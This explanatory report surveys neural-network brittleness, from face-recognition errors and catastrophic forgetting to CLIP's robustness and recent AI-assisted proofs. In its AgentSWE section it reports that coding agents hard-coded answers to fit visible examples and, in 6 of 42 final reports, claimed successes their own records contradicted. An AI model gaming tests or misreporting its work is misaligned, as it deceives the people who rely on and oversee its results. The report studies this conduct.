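The 801 reviewers were volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person. As the setting became stricter, the strangers who were still wrongly matched looked more alike, and reviewers accepted a larger share of them. Even so, far fewer false matches would get through at stricter settings. Reviewers with these error rates would accept about 4,300 of the 49,000 false matches at the loosest setting, and about 100 of the 490 at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

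These totals are rough. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs within each range, which made the task harder than average. On the other hand, the reviewers had two advantages that are missing in police work: all the photographs were clear and frontal, and nobody told the reviewers that an algorithm had already accepted the pair. The reviewers also rejected about a third of the genuine matches. At the strictest setting tested, their error rate varied almost twofold depending on which algorithm had supplied the pairs, although the four algorithms were about equally accurate.

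Search software often shows examiners a short list of the best candidates, because no one could look through 49,000. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of eight, drawn from a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half of the lists included the right person. Passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work gave the right answer 48.1% of the time, no better than the 47.6% scored by a comparison group made up mostly of students. Specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. Years of service made no measurable difference to accuracy among either the passport officers or the specialists.

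The software in that study predates deep networks, but better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people did worse with candidate lists from newer, deep-learning systems, because the wrong candidates looked more like the right one. Adding a person worked so well in the tests by Phillips and colleagues partly because the examiner and the network judged every pair independently, whereas a reviewer of search results sees only faces that the software has already found similar.

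### Look-alikes in a photo line-up

Eyewitnesses face the same difficulty. Argueta and colleagues asked 104 students to study photographs of a man until they could pick out his picture from those of other men. After a short break, the students looked at six photographs, one at a time, and said whether he was among them. He was absent from most of the line-ups. One photograph showed the man ranked most similar to him by ArcFace, a deep network, in a collection of police photographs. The other five were fillers, which stayed the same whatever the size of the collection.

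| Photographs searched | Chose the look-alike | Chose a filler | Correctly chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| About 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Choosing the look-alike puts him at risk of arrest, while choosing a filler puts no one at risk, because police know that the fillers are innocent. With the largest collection, about a third of the students who chose somebody chose him, twice the one in six expected if they had picked at random. They were also somewhat more confident in their choices than students who saw line-ups from the middle-sized collection.

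The experiment used only eight men as culprits, and all the photographs showed Black men, the largest group in the collection. The rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 photographs, so the rate with 49 million is hard to predict. Argueta and colleagues expect a larger effect, since a bigger database is likely to contain a closer look-alike.

A witness's choice does not independently confirm the result of a face search, because the software selected the suspect for resembling the culprit, and the same resemblance can mislead the witness. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up with a suspect identified by face recognition unless they also have other evidence against that person. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

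## Why a face-recognition network cannot process language

Asking a face-recognition network to translate a sentence changes its task, and better photographs would not help. A pneumonia network moved to a new hospital, by contrast, still has the task it was trained for. Taigman and his co-authors described in detail the design of DeepFace, a face-recognition network that nearly matched human accuracy on celebrity photographs. Its inputs and outputs have the wrong format for language, its layers learned features for telling faces apart, and training it on a second task could erase what it learned for the first. These obstacles are real, but researchers have found ways around each of them in later experiments.

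### Only names can come out

DeepFace takes a colour picture 152 pixels wide and 152 pixels high. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so the input is 152 × 152 × 3 = 69,312 numbers. The last layer gives one score to each of the 4,030 people in the training photographs, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of person k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all 4,030 people)

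Suppose the list had only three people, Anna, Ben and Carla, and the network scored them 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Now suppose the photograph shows a printed sentence. Other software normally looks for a face before the network runs, and should stop if it finds none. If somebody skips that step, the network still computes a score for everyone on its list. The scores might be −10, −11 and −12, far lower than for any real face, but softmax would again give 67%, 24% and 9% because it depends only on the differences between scores. Its outputs are percentages for the people on the list and always add up to 100%, so the network cannot output "nobody" or a translation.

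To compare two photographs, Taigman and colleagues removed this last layer and used the output of the layer before it as a numerical description of each face. Comparing photographs of two sentences this way would produce a similarity score, which is no closer to a translation than the last layer's output.

An engineer could easily relabel the 4,030 outputs as 4,030 common words without changing any weights, and DeepFace would then output a word for every picture. But the words would be unrelated to the pictures, because a picture of Anna would produce whichever word had replaced her name. To produce useful words, the network would need earlier layers that carry information about text.

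### Features that tell faces apart

DeepFace's loss on a photograph is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the right person. If the photograph shows Anna and p is 0.67, the loss is 0.40, and raising p to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. Training therefore favours features that help to tell apart the 4,030 people in the training set, not features that distinguish the word "cat" from "mat".

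The design makes DeepFace even less suitable for text. Its first layers detect simple edges and textures across the whole picture, and would presumably respond to the strokes of letters too. The next three layers have separate weights for each region. If the letter "e" appeared at both ends of a line, different weights would process each copy, so what the network learned about the letter in one place would not carry over to the other. More than 95% of DeepFace's 120 million weights are in these regional layers and the two layers after them.

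In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) tested how specialised such features become, using two tasks much more alike than recognising faces and processing language. They trained some networks to recognise faces, some to recognise objects, and some to do both. A network trained only on faces has no outputs for objects, so a fair comparison has to use its internal features. The networks trained on a single task did poorly on the other one, although both kinds had learned from photographs.

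The networks trained on both face and object recognition did well on both. To see how, Dobs and colleagues switched off the units most important for one task and measured the effect on each. In the later layers, switching off the face units hurt face recognition much more than object recognition, and the reverse was true for the object units. The network had divided into two partly separate pathways, although Nancy Kanwisher, the neuroscientist who led the work, said the team had built nothing specific to faces into it. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early steps remained general and only the final stages were specific to faces.

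This result supports the idea that features are specific to a task, but it also shows that one network can hold features for two tasks. The degree of separation varied when the researchers tried other visual categories, so a second task does not always need its own pathway. The mix of training tasks can also affect how a network represents pictures that belong to neither task. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied objects that happen to look like faces and found that networks represented them more like people do if their training had included classifying objects.

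### Losing the first task while learning the second

If an engineer gave DeepFace new outputs for words and fine-tuned it on photographs of text, the network might learn to read some words, but it could lose its ability to recognise faces. This loss is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989.

A small network trained on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 6, until it got them right. It then trained on 17 sums involving the number two, and after a single round it could no longer answer the old ones properly. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Adding units or slowing the training did not solve the problem.

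The tile function from the start of this report, output = w × side, shows why this happens. Training on areas moved w to 2, which gives the right area of 4 for a tile of side 2. If we then train the function to estimate the tile's perimeter, which is 8, w moves to 4. The function now also gives 8 for the area, which should be 4. The loss in the second round measured only errors in the perimeter, so nothing kept w at 2.

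A single weight cannot satisfy both tasks, but a large network usually has many combinations of weights that can. McCloskey and Cohen found no catastrophic interference when they trained a network on old and new material together. This is still a simple and effective remedy, but it requires keeping examples of every old task.

### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy that does not replay the old data. They called it elastic weight consolidation, because it works as if a spring tied each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

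loss on B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (weight − old weight)²

F, the stiffness of a weight's spring, estimates how sharply the loss on task A would rise if that weight changed. The method calculates F from gradients after training on A. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

Take two weights that both equal 1 after task A, with F = 10 for the first and F = 0.1 for the second. Task B needs them to add up to 4, so its loss is (first + second − 4)². With λ = 1, the results are:

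| Training on task B | Final weights | Rise in loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No springs | 2.00 and 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equally stiff springs (10 and 10) | 1.29 and 1.29 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (10 and 0.1) | 1.02 and 2.89 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training on task B ruins the network's performance on task A, while penalizing changes to both weights equally prevents it from learning task B. Elastic weight consolidation barely changes the weight that is important for task A and makes nearly all of the change in the other.

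Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks that learned to read handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels of every picture in a different fixed order, so the network had to learn the digits again from new patterns. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks. When all its connections were held equally firmly to their old values, it could not learn the new ones. With the elastic method, it learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

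A harder test trained DQN on sets of ten Atari games, which came up in random order and could return later. Each game was worth at most 1 point, given for human-level play, for a maximum total of 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1, and the network never learned to play more than one game. It learned several with the springs, but scored less than ten separate networks would have.

A larger network, with about four times as many weights as the standard DQN, also helped the method, as did a few weights specific to each game and an extra component that identified the game on the screen. The estimates of F were imperfect, since the Breakout score still fell when the researchers added noise only to weights estimated to be irrelevant to that game.

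### Forgetting in language models

Large language models also forget when developers fine-tune them, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The paper compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, with tasks that included following instructions and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning did at least as well on the new task.

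Chen and colleagues traced the advantage to the data. A supplied answer may be one the model would almost never have written, so learning it can require large changes. The model's own answers are already fairly probable, so strengthening the good ones changes the model less. The other parts of the training method that the researchers varied did not explain the difference.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from dozens of training runs on language and simulated robot tasks. It measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's output probabilities from the original model's, and found that this distance predicted the amount of forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task with a much smaller shift.

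Despite both findings, models can still forget during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method for training language models to act in several steps, parts of which depend on the model still following written instructions. The model gradually lost that ability, and in every training run the score eventually collapsed to zero. The researchers stopped training before the problem became noticeable, and also tried penalising changes from the original model's outputs. Their method can learn from stored experience as well as fresh answers, which might make forgetting worse if Chen and colleagues are right, but the experiment did not test this. *CFA* (2026) proposes another remedy for forgetting during reinforcement learning, so researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026.

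### A network that had never seen a face

Despite specialised features and forgetting, a network can be useful for some tasks outside its training, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They used software and two human checkers to remove every picture containing a face from ImageNet, including cartoons and the faces of monkeys and apes. They also dropped categories left with too few pictures. This reduced the training set from about 1.28 million pictures to 662,619, on which they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

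They then froze the layers that extract features and trained a new classifier on top to sort images into 204 kinds of object and one category for faces. The network recognised 86.5% of new face photographs as faces, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. With another new classifier, it named the right person out of 133 in 69.3% of photographs, compared with 65.9% for the ordinary AlexNet and less than 1% for guessing. A second network design gave similar results.

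Only the frozen layers had never been shown a face. The classifier that named people was trained on 250 photographs of each person, 33,250 in all. Its first layer alone connected 43,264 inputs to 4,096 units, which takes about 177 million weights, more than the whole of DeepFace. The experiment is therefore good evidence that features learned from dogs and furniture contain enough information to tell faces apart, but not that a network can do so without any training on faces.

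Xu and colleagues' result need not contradict that of Dobs and colleagues, whose object networks did poorly on faces. General features can support some face recognition, and training on faces can still make it far better. Xu and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary AlexNet, which had seen faces only incidentally while learning to recognise objects. DeepFace, trained specifically on faces, named the right person out of 4,030 in about 91% of held-out Facebook photographs. The two tests used different photographs, so the scores are not directly comparable, but DeepFace had the much harder task of choosing among 30 times as many people.

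In the ordinary AlexNet, the units that responded most to faces were more active when the faces were upright than when they were upside down. Orientation made no significant difference in the network trained without faces, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network treated faces much like any other object.

### A language network that sorts pictures

Adapting a language model to pictures is a much larger change than going from faces to furniture, which are both visible objects. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*. They froze the layers that do nearly all the computation in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. They trained only new input and output layers, the values that mark each item's position, and some settings that rescale the signals between layers. These made up about 0.1% of the weights.

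The team cut each picture into small squares and fed them to the mostly frozen language model one after another, as if they were words. The model correctly identified 98.0% of handwritten digits and 68.2% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, such as cats and trucks, so guessing would score 10%. A larger version reached 72.1% on CIFAR-10.

Language training accounts for only part of this. When Lu and colleagues froze a network with random weights instead, it still scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and 91.7% on the digits. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites several earlier studies in which networks with random weights could also classify images. Random layers scramble a picture but preserve some of its information, which the trained layers can learn to use.

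Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen language model did about as well as networks trained in full, but *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that this result depended on the size of the training steps. Steps that suited the frozen network were too large for one whose weights could all change. When each version was trained with a suitable step size, the fully trained network did better than the frozen one. The harder test in the table gave the network greyscale images one pixel at a time.

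| Starting weights | Inner layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Frozen | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Language model | Frozen | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random | Trained | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Language model | Trained | 77.7% | 67.8% |

When all the weights could change during training, starting from a language model still helped on the harder test but made no difference on ordinary CIFAR-10. Something learned from text can evidently help with pictures, though the benefit varies with the task.

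To process language, DeepFace would have to transfer what it learned from pictures to symbols. In their closest test of this, Lu and colleagues froze a transformer trained on photographs and gave it nested arithmetic such as "the largest of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3". It scored 37.4%, compared with 38.4% for the language model and 34.3% for random weights. These scores are weak evidence about such transfer, because Rothermel and colleagues later found that the software had cut off the longer strings and dropped the closing brackets, which made many of the problems impossible to solve.

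### One set of weights for 604 tasks

Retraining a network for each new task leaves its user with a separate network for each one. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind network of about 1.2 billion weights that removed this limit. A single copy could hold a conversation, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato avoided DeepFace's format problem by turning everything into one sequence of pieces called tokens. It split text into fragments from a list of 32,000, cut pictures into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and represented button presses and joint movements as whole numbers. The network then predicted text and actions one token at a time, but it did not predict pictures. A short demonstration at the start usually showed which task to perform.

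Its training also avoided the conditions that cause catastrophic forgetting, because each batch mixed examples from many kinds of task. An update that improved its play at Pong but ruined its captions would not have lowered the total loss much. The same remedy had worked for McCloskey and Cohen on a much smaller scale.

Reed and colleagues scored each simulated task on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist program that had supplied the training examples. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached at least the average human score in 23 Atari games, but not in Breakout. Its conversation was much weaker, with replies that were often superficial or factually wrong. Ordinary text made up only 6.7% of its training data, and most of the rest came from games, simulations and robots.

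Training on many kinds of task seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human in 44 games. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and they suggest that a larger network might close the gap. Gato also depended on specialists, learning most of its games and simulated tasks by imitating programs already trained on them with reinforcement learning.

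Reed and colleagues tested how far Gato's skills carried over by fine-tuning a smaller version on a few demonstrations of each of four tasks left out of its training. Earlier training on all the data helped it balance a pole and assemble parts with a simulated robot. Earlier training on text and pictures alone did not help with the pole and made the assembly worse, probably because neither task involved images. It did help in a three-dimensional world where the network had to find apples by sight. In the Atari game Boxing, no earlier training helped, and a network starting from random weights seemed to do better.

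The results on the real robot were more encouraging. Gato's original stacking examples all showed a red block going on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, along with some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

### A general method and a general network

Reed and colleagues point out that "multi-task learning" refers to two different achievements. In one, researchers use the same design and settings for every task but train a new set of weights each time, so each trained network does only one task. DeepMind did this with DQN on 49 Atari games and with AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go. In the other, a single set of weights does all the tasks, as in Gato and the general models of 2025 and 2026.

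DeepFace was built only to recognize faces, but the method used to train it is general. Gradient descent and backpropagation also set the weights of language models, and a language model's last step is commonly the same softmax formula. In DeepFace, that formula can only return names from a list of people. A language model's list contains fragments of text instead, and the model adds each chosen fragment to its input before choosing the next. By repeating this step, the model can produce sentences of almost any length from a fixed list.

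DeepFace therefore cannot process language with its existing weights, but this does not mean that deep networks cannot learn both faces and language. Retraining could change what DeepFace does, but only by changing those weights. Even a general network has this kind of limit. Gato could handle hundreds of tasks because its training had included them, but that training did not help it learn Boxing.

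## Whether training on much broader data removes brittleness

DQN trained on one Atari game at a time, and the pneumonia network trained on X-rays from two hospitals. Perhaps such networks were brittle only because their training data was so narrow, and a network trained on broad enough data will rarely encounter anything unfamiliar. Some evidence supports this, since networks trained on about 5 billion images came much closer to people at recognising broken outlines.

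A higher score after broader training can have two causes. The network may generalise better to unfamiliar inputs, or the broader data may cover more of the test's inputs, leaving fewer of them unfamiliar. Wider coverage is useful, but it does not help with inputs that the training data missed.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, let researchers test this on pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

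CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Training treats the lists as vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In each batch of 32,768 picture-caption pairs, training adjusts both networks to raise each picture's similarity to its own caption and lower its similarity to the other captions.

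Suppose a batch has only three captions, "a dog on a beach", "a wolf in snow" and "a red bus", and a picture of the dog has similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to them. CLIP multiplies these by a learned scale, say 20, to get 6, 4 and 2. The softmax formula that DeepFace used for names then gives the right caption a probability of 87%, and the loss is −ln(0.87), or 0.14. Training also computes a loss for matching each caption to the right picture, and averages the two losses.

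To sort photographs into dogs, cars and bottles, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. Unlike DeepFace's list of names, the list of captions can change with every test. This is called zero-shot use because CLIP does not train on any of the test's own examples. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 had trained on.

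CLIP also beat people at naming 37 breeds of cat and dog. It was right 93.5% of the time, while five people who had seen no examples averaged 53.7%. CLIP probably did better because its 400 million training captions must have named these breeds many times. But one sample picture of each breed raised the people's average to 75.7%, and almost all of the gain came on pictures they had been unsure about. A classifier fitted to CLIP's features needed about 16 labelled pictures per category to match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

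### Effective robustness

Radford and his co-authors tested CLIP on seven sets of pictures that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, including ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a collection of sketches. ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on the ImageNet test. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%.

Accuracy on a shifted test is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a network that is better at recognising objects tends to do better on every test. Researchers therefore plot many ImageNet-trained networks on a graph, with accuracy on the old test along one axis and accuracy on the new test along the other. After some rescaling the points lie close to a line, which shows how well a network with a given score on the old test usually does on the new one. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in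 *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use this definition:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy the line predicts from the old test

Most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, and CLIP loses about 6. For a network that scores 75% on ImageNet, the line would predict about 63% on ImageNetV2. A version of CLIP with the same ImageNet score would get about 69% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness would be 6 points. A person who scored 75% on both tests would have an effective robustness of about 12 points.

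This comparison favours CLIP because the networks that define the line trained on ImageNet and CLIP did not. Their scores on the old test are therefore unusually high for their general ability. Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features, using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the seven shifted tests fell slightly. The line predicts much higher accuracy on the shifted tests for a network that scores 85.4% on ImageNet, so almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, even though it recognised the shifted pictures nearly as well as before.

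The experiment also shows that a large gain on an ordinary benchmark may not carry over to other tests. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, equal to about three years of progress at the time, but average accuracy on the shifted tests did not improve. Accuracy rose noticeably on only one of them, ImageNetV2, which was built to resemble ImageNet.

### Varied data or familiar pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of captions in training, their use in testing, and the method of comparing matched and mismatched pairs of images and captions.

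Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data as the explanation. Networks trained on random subsets of the same collection were less accurate but stayed on the same line. To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's photographs. They trained networks either to match these photographs with their text or to predict the usual labels. The caption-trained networks stayed close to the ordinary ImageNet line, so captions alone added little or no robustness.

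Fang and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier on more varied pictures with almost no language. They searched the captions of 15 million Flickr pictures for the names of ImageNet's categories, used the matches as labels and threw the rest of the text away. The classifier performed about as well as CLIP did when trained on the same pictures. They concluded that the variety of the pictures explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

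*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes the finding about captions. The experiment with ImageNet's photographs leaves some room for doubt, because its best caption-trained network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, and captions might matter more for a more accurate network.

If varied data is the cause, it could work through either coverage or generalisation. A web collection contains sketches, so a test on sketches may not be a distribution shift for a network trained on it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and found that about 3% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in it.

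For each sketch in the test, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every picture from their web collection that was more similar to the sketch. This left the web data no closer to the test than ImageNet was. They removed 8.3 million of the 201 million pictures and trained CLIP again from scratch. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ImageNet, and the usual trend predicts about 14% on sketches for a model with that score. Its effective robustness, the gap between its actual and predicted accuracy, was therefore still roughly 31 points.

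Near-copies of the test pictures therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the researchers had removed only sketches that closely resembled those in the test from the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and teapots.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed all renditions, such as sketches and paintings, from the training data. They sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, then trained classifiers on these to sort the rest. One of the pruned collections from 2023 contained at least 12 million renditions, or 6.4% of its pictures. In ImageNet the share was at least 0.4%.

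They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures that the classifier was confident were natural. It did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to a new domain. "Illusion" seems too strong for the two experiments taken together. CLIP may have learned what sketches look like from sketches of cats and what dogs look like from photographs, then combined the two to recognise a sketched dog. That would be real generalisation, but it depends on having some sketches in the training data. The 2024 experiments also found some transfer from one style to the other, so natural photographs alone were of some use for recognising sketches.

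### Problems that nobody had solved

The general models of 2025 and 2026 were trained on much broader data than CLIP was. Developers typically train them first on text and other material from the internet, then use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether these models can do more than repeat their training data, because the data cannot contain a solution nobody has found.

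In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had released the first solution in September.

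Claude had expert guidance on the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose where to look, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one that seemed to let him combine two ideas. Alpöge says Claude made an important suggestion near the end of the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts the months of expert guidance behind the proof with OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results in October. Most of those results came from a single prompt, so expert guidance cannot explain all of the models' success.

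The same report quotes a number theorist who says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Claude had probably trained on much of that work. But mathematicians also build new proofs from old results, and combining familiar ideas in a way nobody had managed before is a demanding kind of generalisation.

These results are strong evidence that general models can do more than reproduce what they have seen. They are weaker evidence about brittleness, which is how often a model fails after a change that a person would handle easily. In mathematics, a reliable checker can discard every failed attempt. If a model solved a problem in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A doctor using a model to read one patient's scan has no such checker, so a 1% success rate would be useless.

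Robot control is a very different task for a model trained largely on text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The result is good evidence of breadth, but it does not show how different the tasks were from anything in the model's training.

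### Programs that fit only their examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) found that programs written by general models can fail in ways that look much like shortcut learning. The researchers asked coding agents, which are language models that can write and run software, to build or improve other agents, such as one that answers questions about a database. In most of the tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, which it could use to test and revise its program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on six cases that the coding agent had never seen.

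The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and Qwen3.6. The table gives scores on the visible and unseen cases in three parts of the study.

| Task | Visible cases | Unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Building from scratch, 11 attempts that ended at 90 or above | 90 or above | 9.9 |
| Building from scratch, with more time to handle each case | 70.3 | 31.5 |
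| Improving a working agent, average gain | 13.1 | 1.8 |

Some drop in the first row is expected, because the researchers selected attempts with high scores on the visible examples, and luck will have raised some of those scores. But all 50 attempts at building from scratch averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases, so a score of 90 on the examples did not indicate a better program.

Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a database agent for which Qwen3.6 wrote 2,073 lines of code, including queries prepared specifically for the two examples. The agent scored 96 at the end of development but failed all six unseen runs, five of them almost immediately because it did not recognise the type of request.

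Some failures had causes other than fitting the examples too closely. Of the 270 unseen runs that the researchers could trace, 58% failed basic checks, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. By design, the unseen cases also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. The last row of the table gives a cleaner comparison because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. On one set of office-style tasks, two DeepSeek models wrote programs that looked for keywords and followed a ready-made plan for each familiar category. These programs gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases but lost about 15 points each on the unseen ones.

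The coding agents had the full requirement, so missing information does not explain why they hard-coded answers. They also sometimes hid the problem, as happened with MYCIN's cholera advice. In 6 of 42 final reports on newly built programs, they claimed successes that their own records contradicted.

AgentSWE scored the programs that language models built, so it doesn't show that the models themselves lose their skill when an input changes slightly. Nobody measured how well human programmers would do with two examples and the same limits. Results also varied a great deal, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at one task. The tests did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public models of December 2026, which may do considerably better.

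### Jagged intelligence

Researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for a mixture of impressive abilities and basic blunders. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) links the term to an essay by computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and shows how this mixture can arise. He trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order.

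Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sequence of symbols, 16 for the starting position and one for each move. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled puzzles, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions. On 3,000 new puzzles, the model failed only twice. Memorization can't explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

He then gave the model a puzzle that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also failed when given a puzzle that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

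A random scramble is almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random puzzles would contain 0.33 such scrambles on average. The model had almost certainly never seen a puzzle that started one move from the solution. It had learned from positions that close a million times, because every one of the teaching program's solutions passed through one, but always at the end of a long sequence of moves.

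People who can solve hard puzzles can almost always solve easy ones, so a test made of hard puzzles would be a reasonable way to examine a person. The same test would have completely missed the weakness of Bhatia's model on easy puzzles. But that model was trained on one narrow task, so its failure does not show how brittle Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra is. Broader training could weaken the mechanism behind the failure, for instance if the data included puzzles at every level of difficulty.

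Mitchell has long argued that a high test score does not show that a model has the ability the same score would suggest in a person. She and Martha Lewis gave letter puzzles, such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?", to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then repeated them with the alphabet in a different order. People continued to do well, but the models did much worse. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the result doesn't show what current AI can do. The design is still useful because a researcher can invent a new alphabet after a model has finished training.

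### Two debates about novelty

Gary Marcus made a broader case against deep learning in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*. He distinguished interpolation, which fills in answers between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them, and argued that networks generally need test data similar to their training data. In one of his examples, researchers added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. He also argued that DQN had not really learned what a tunnel was in Breakout, since related programs failed after small changes to the game.

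Marcus suggested at the time that deep learning might be approaching a wall, but progress since then has gone strongly against that forecast. His narrower warning about unfamiliar circumstances has held up better, and he repeated it after amateurs beat KataGo. He also expected that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it. The Riemann proof combined the two, since Claude, which is a neural network, helped to find the argument and Lean checked it by fixed logical rules.

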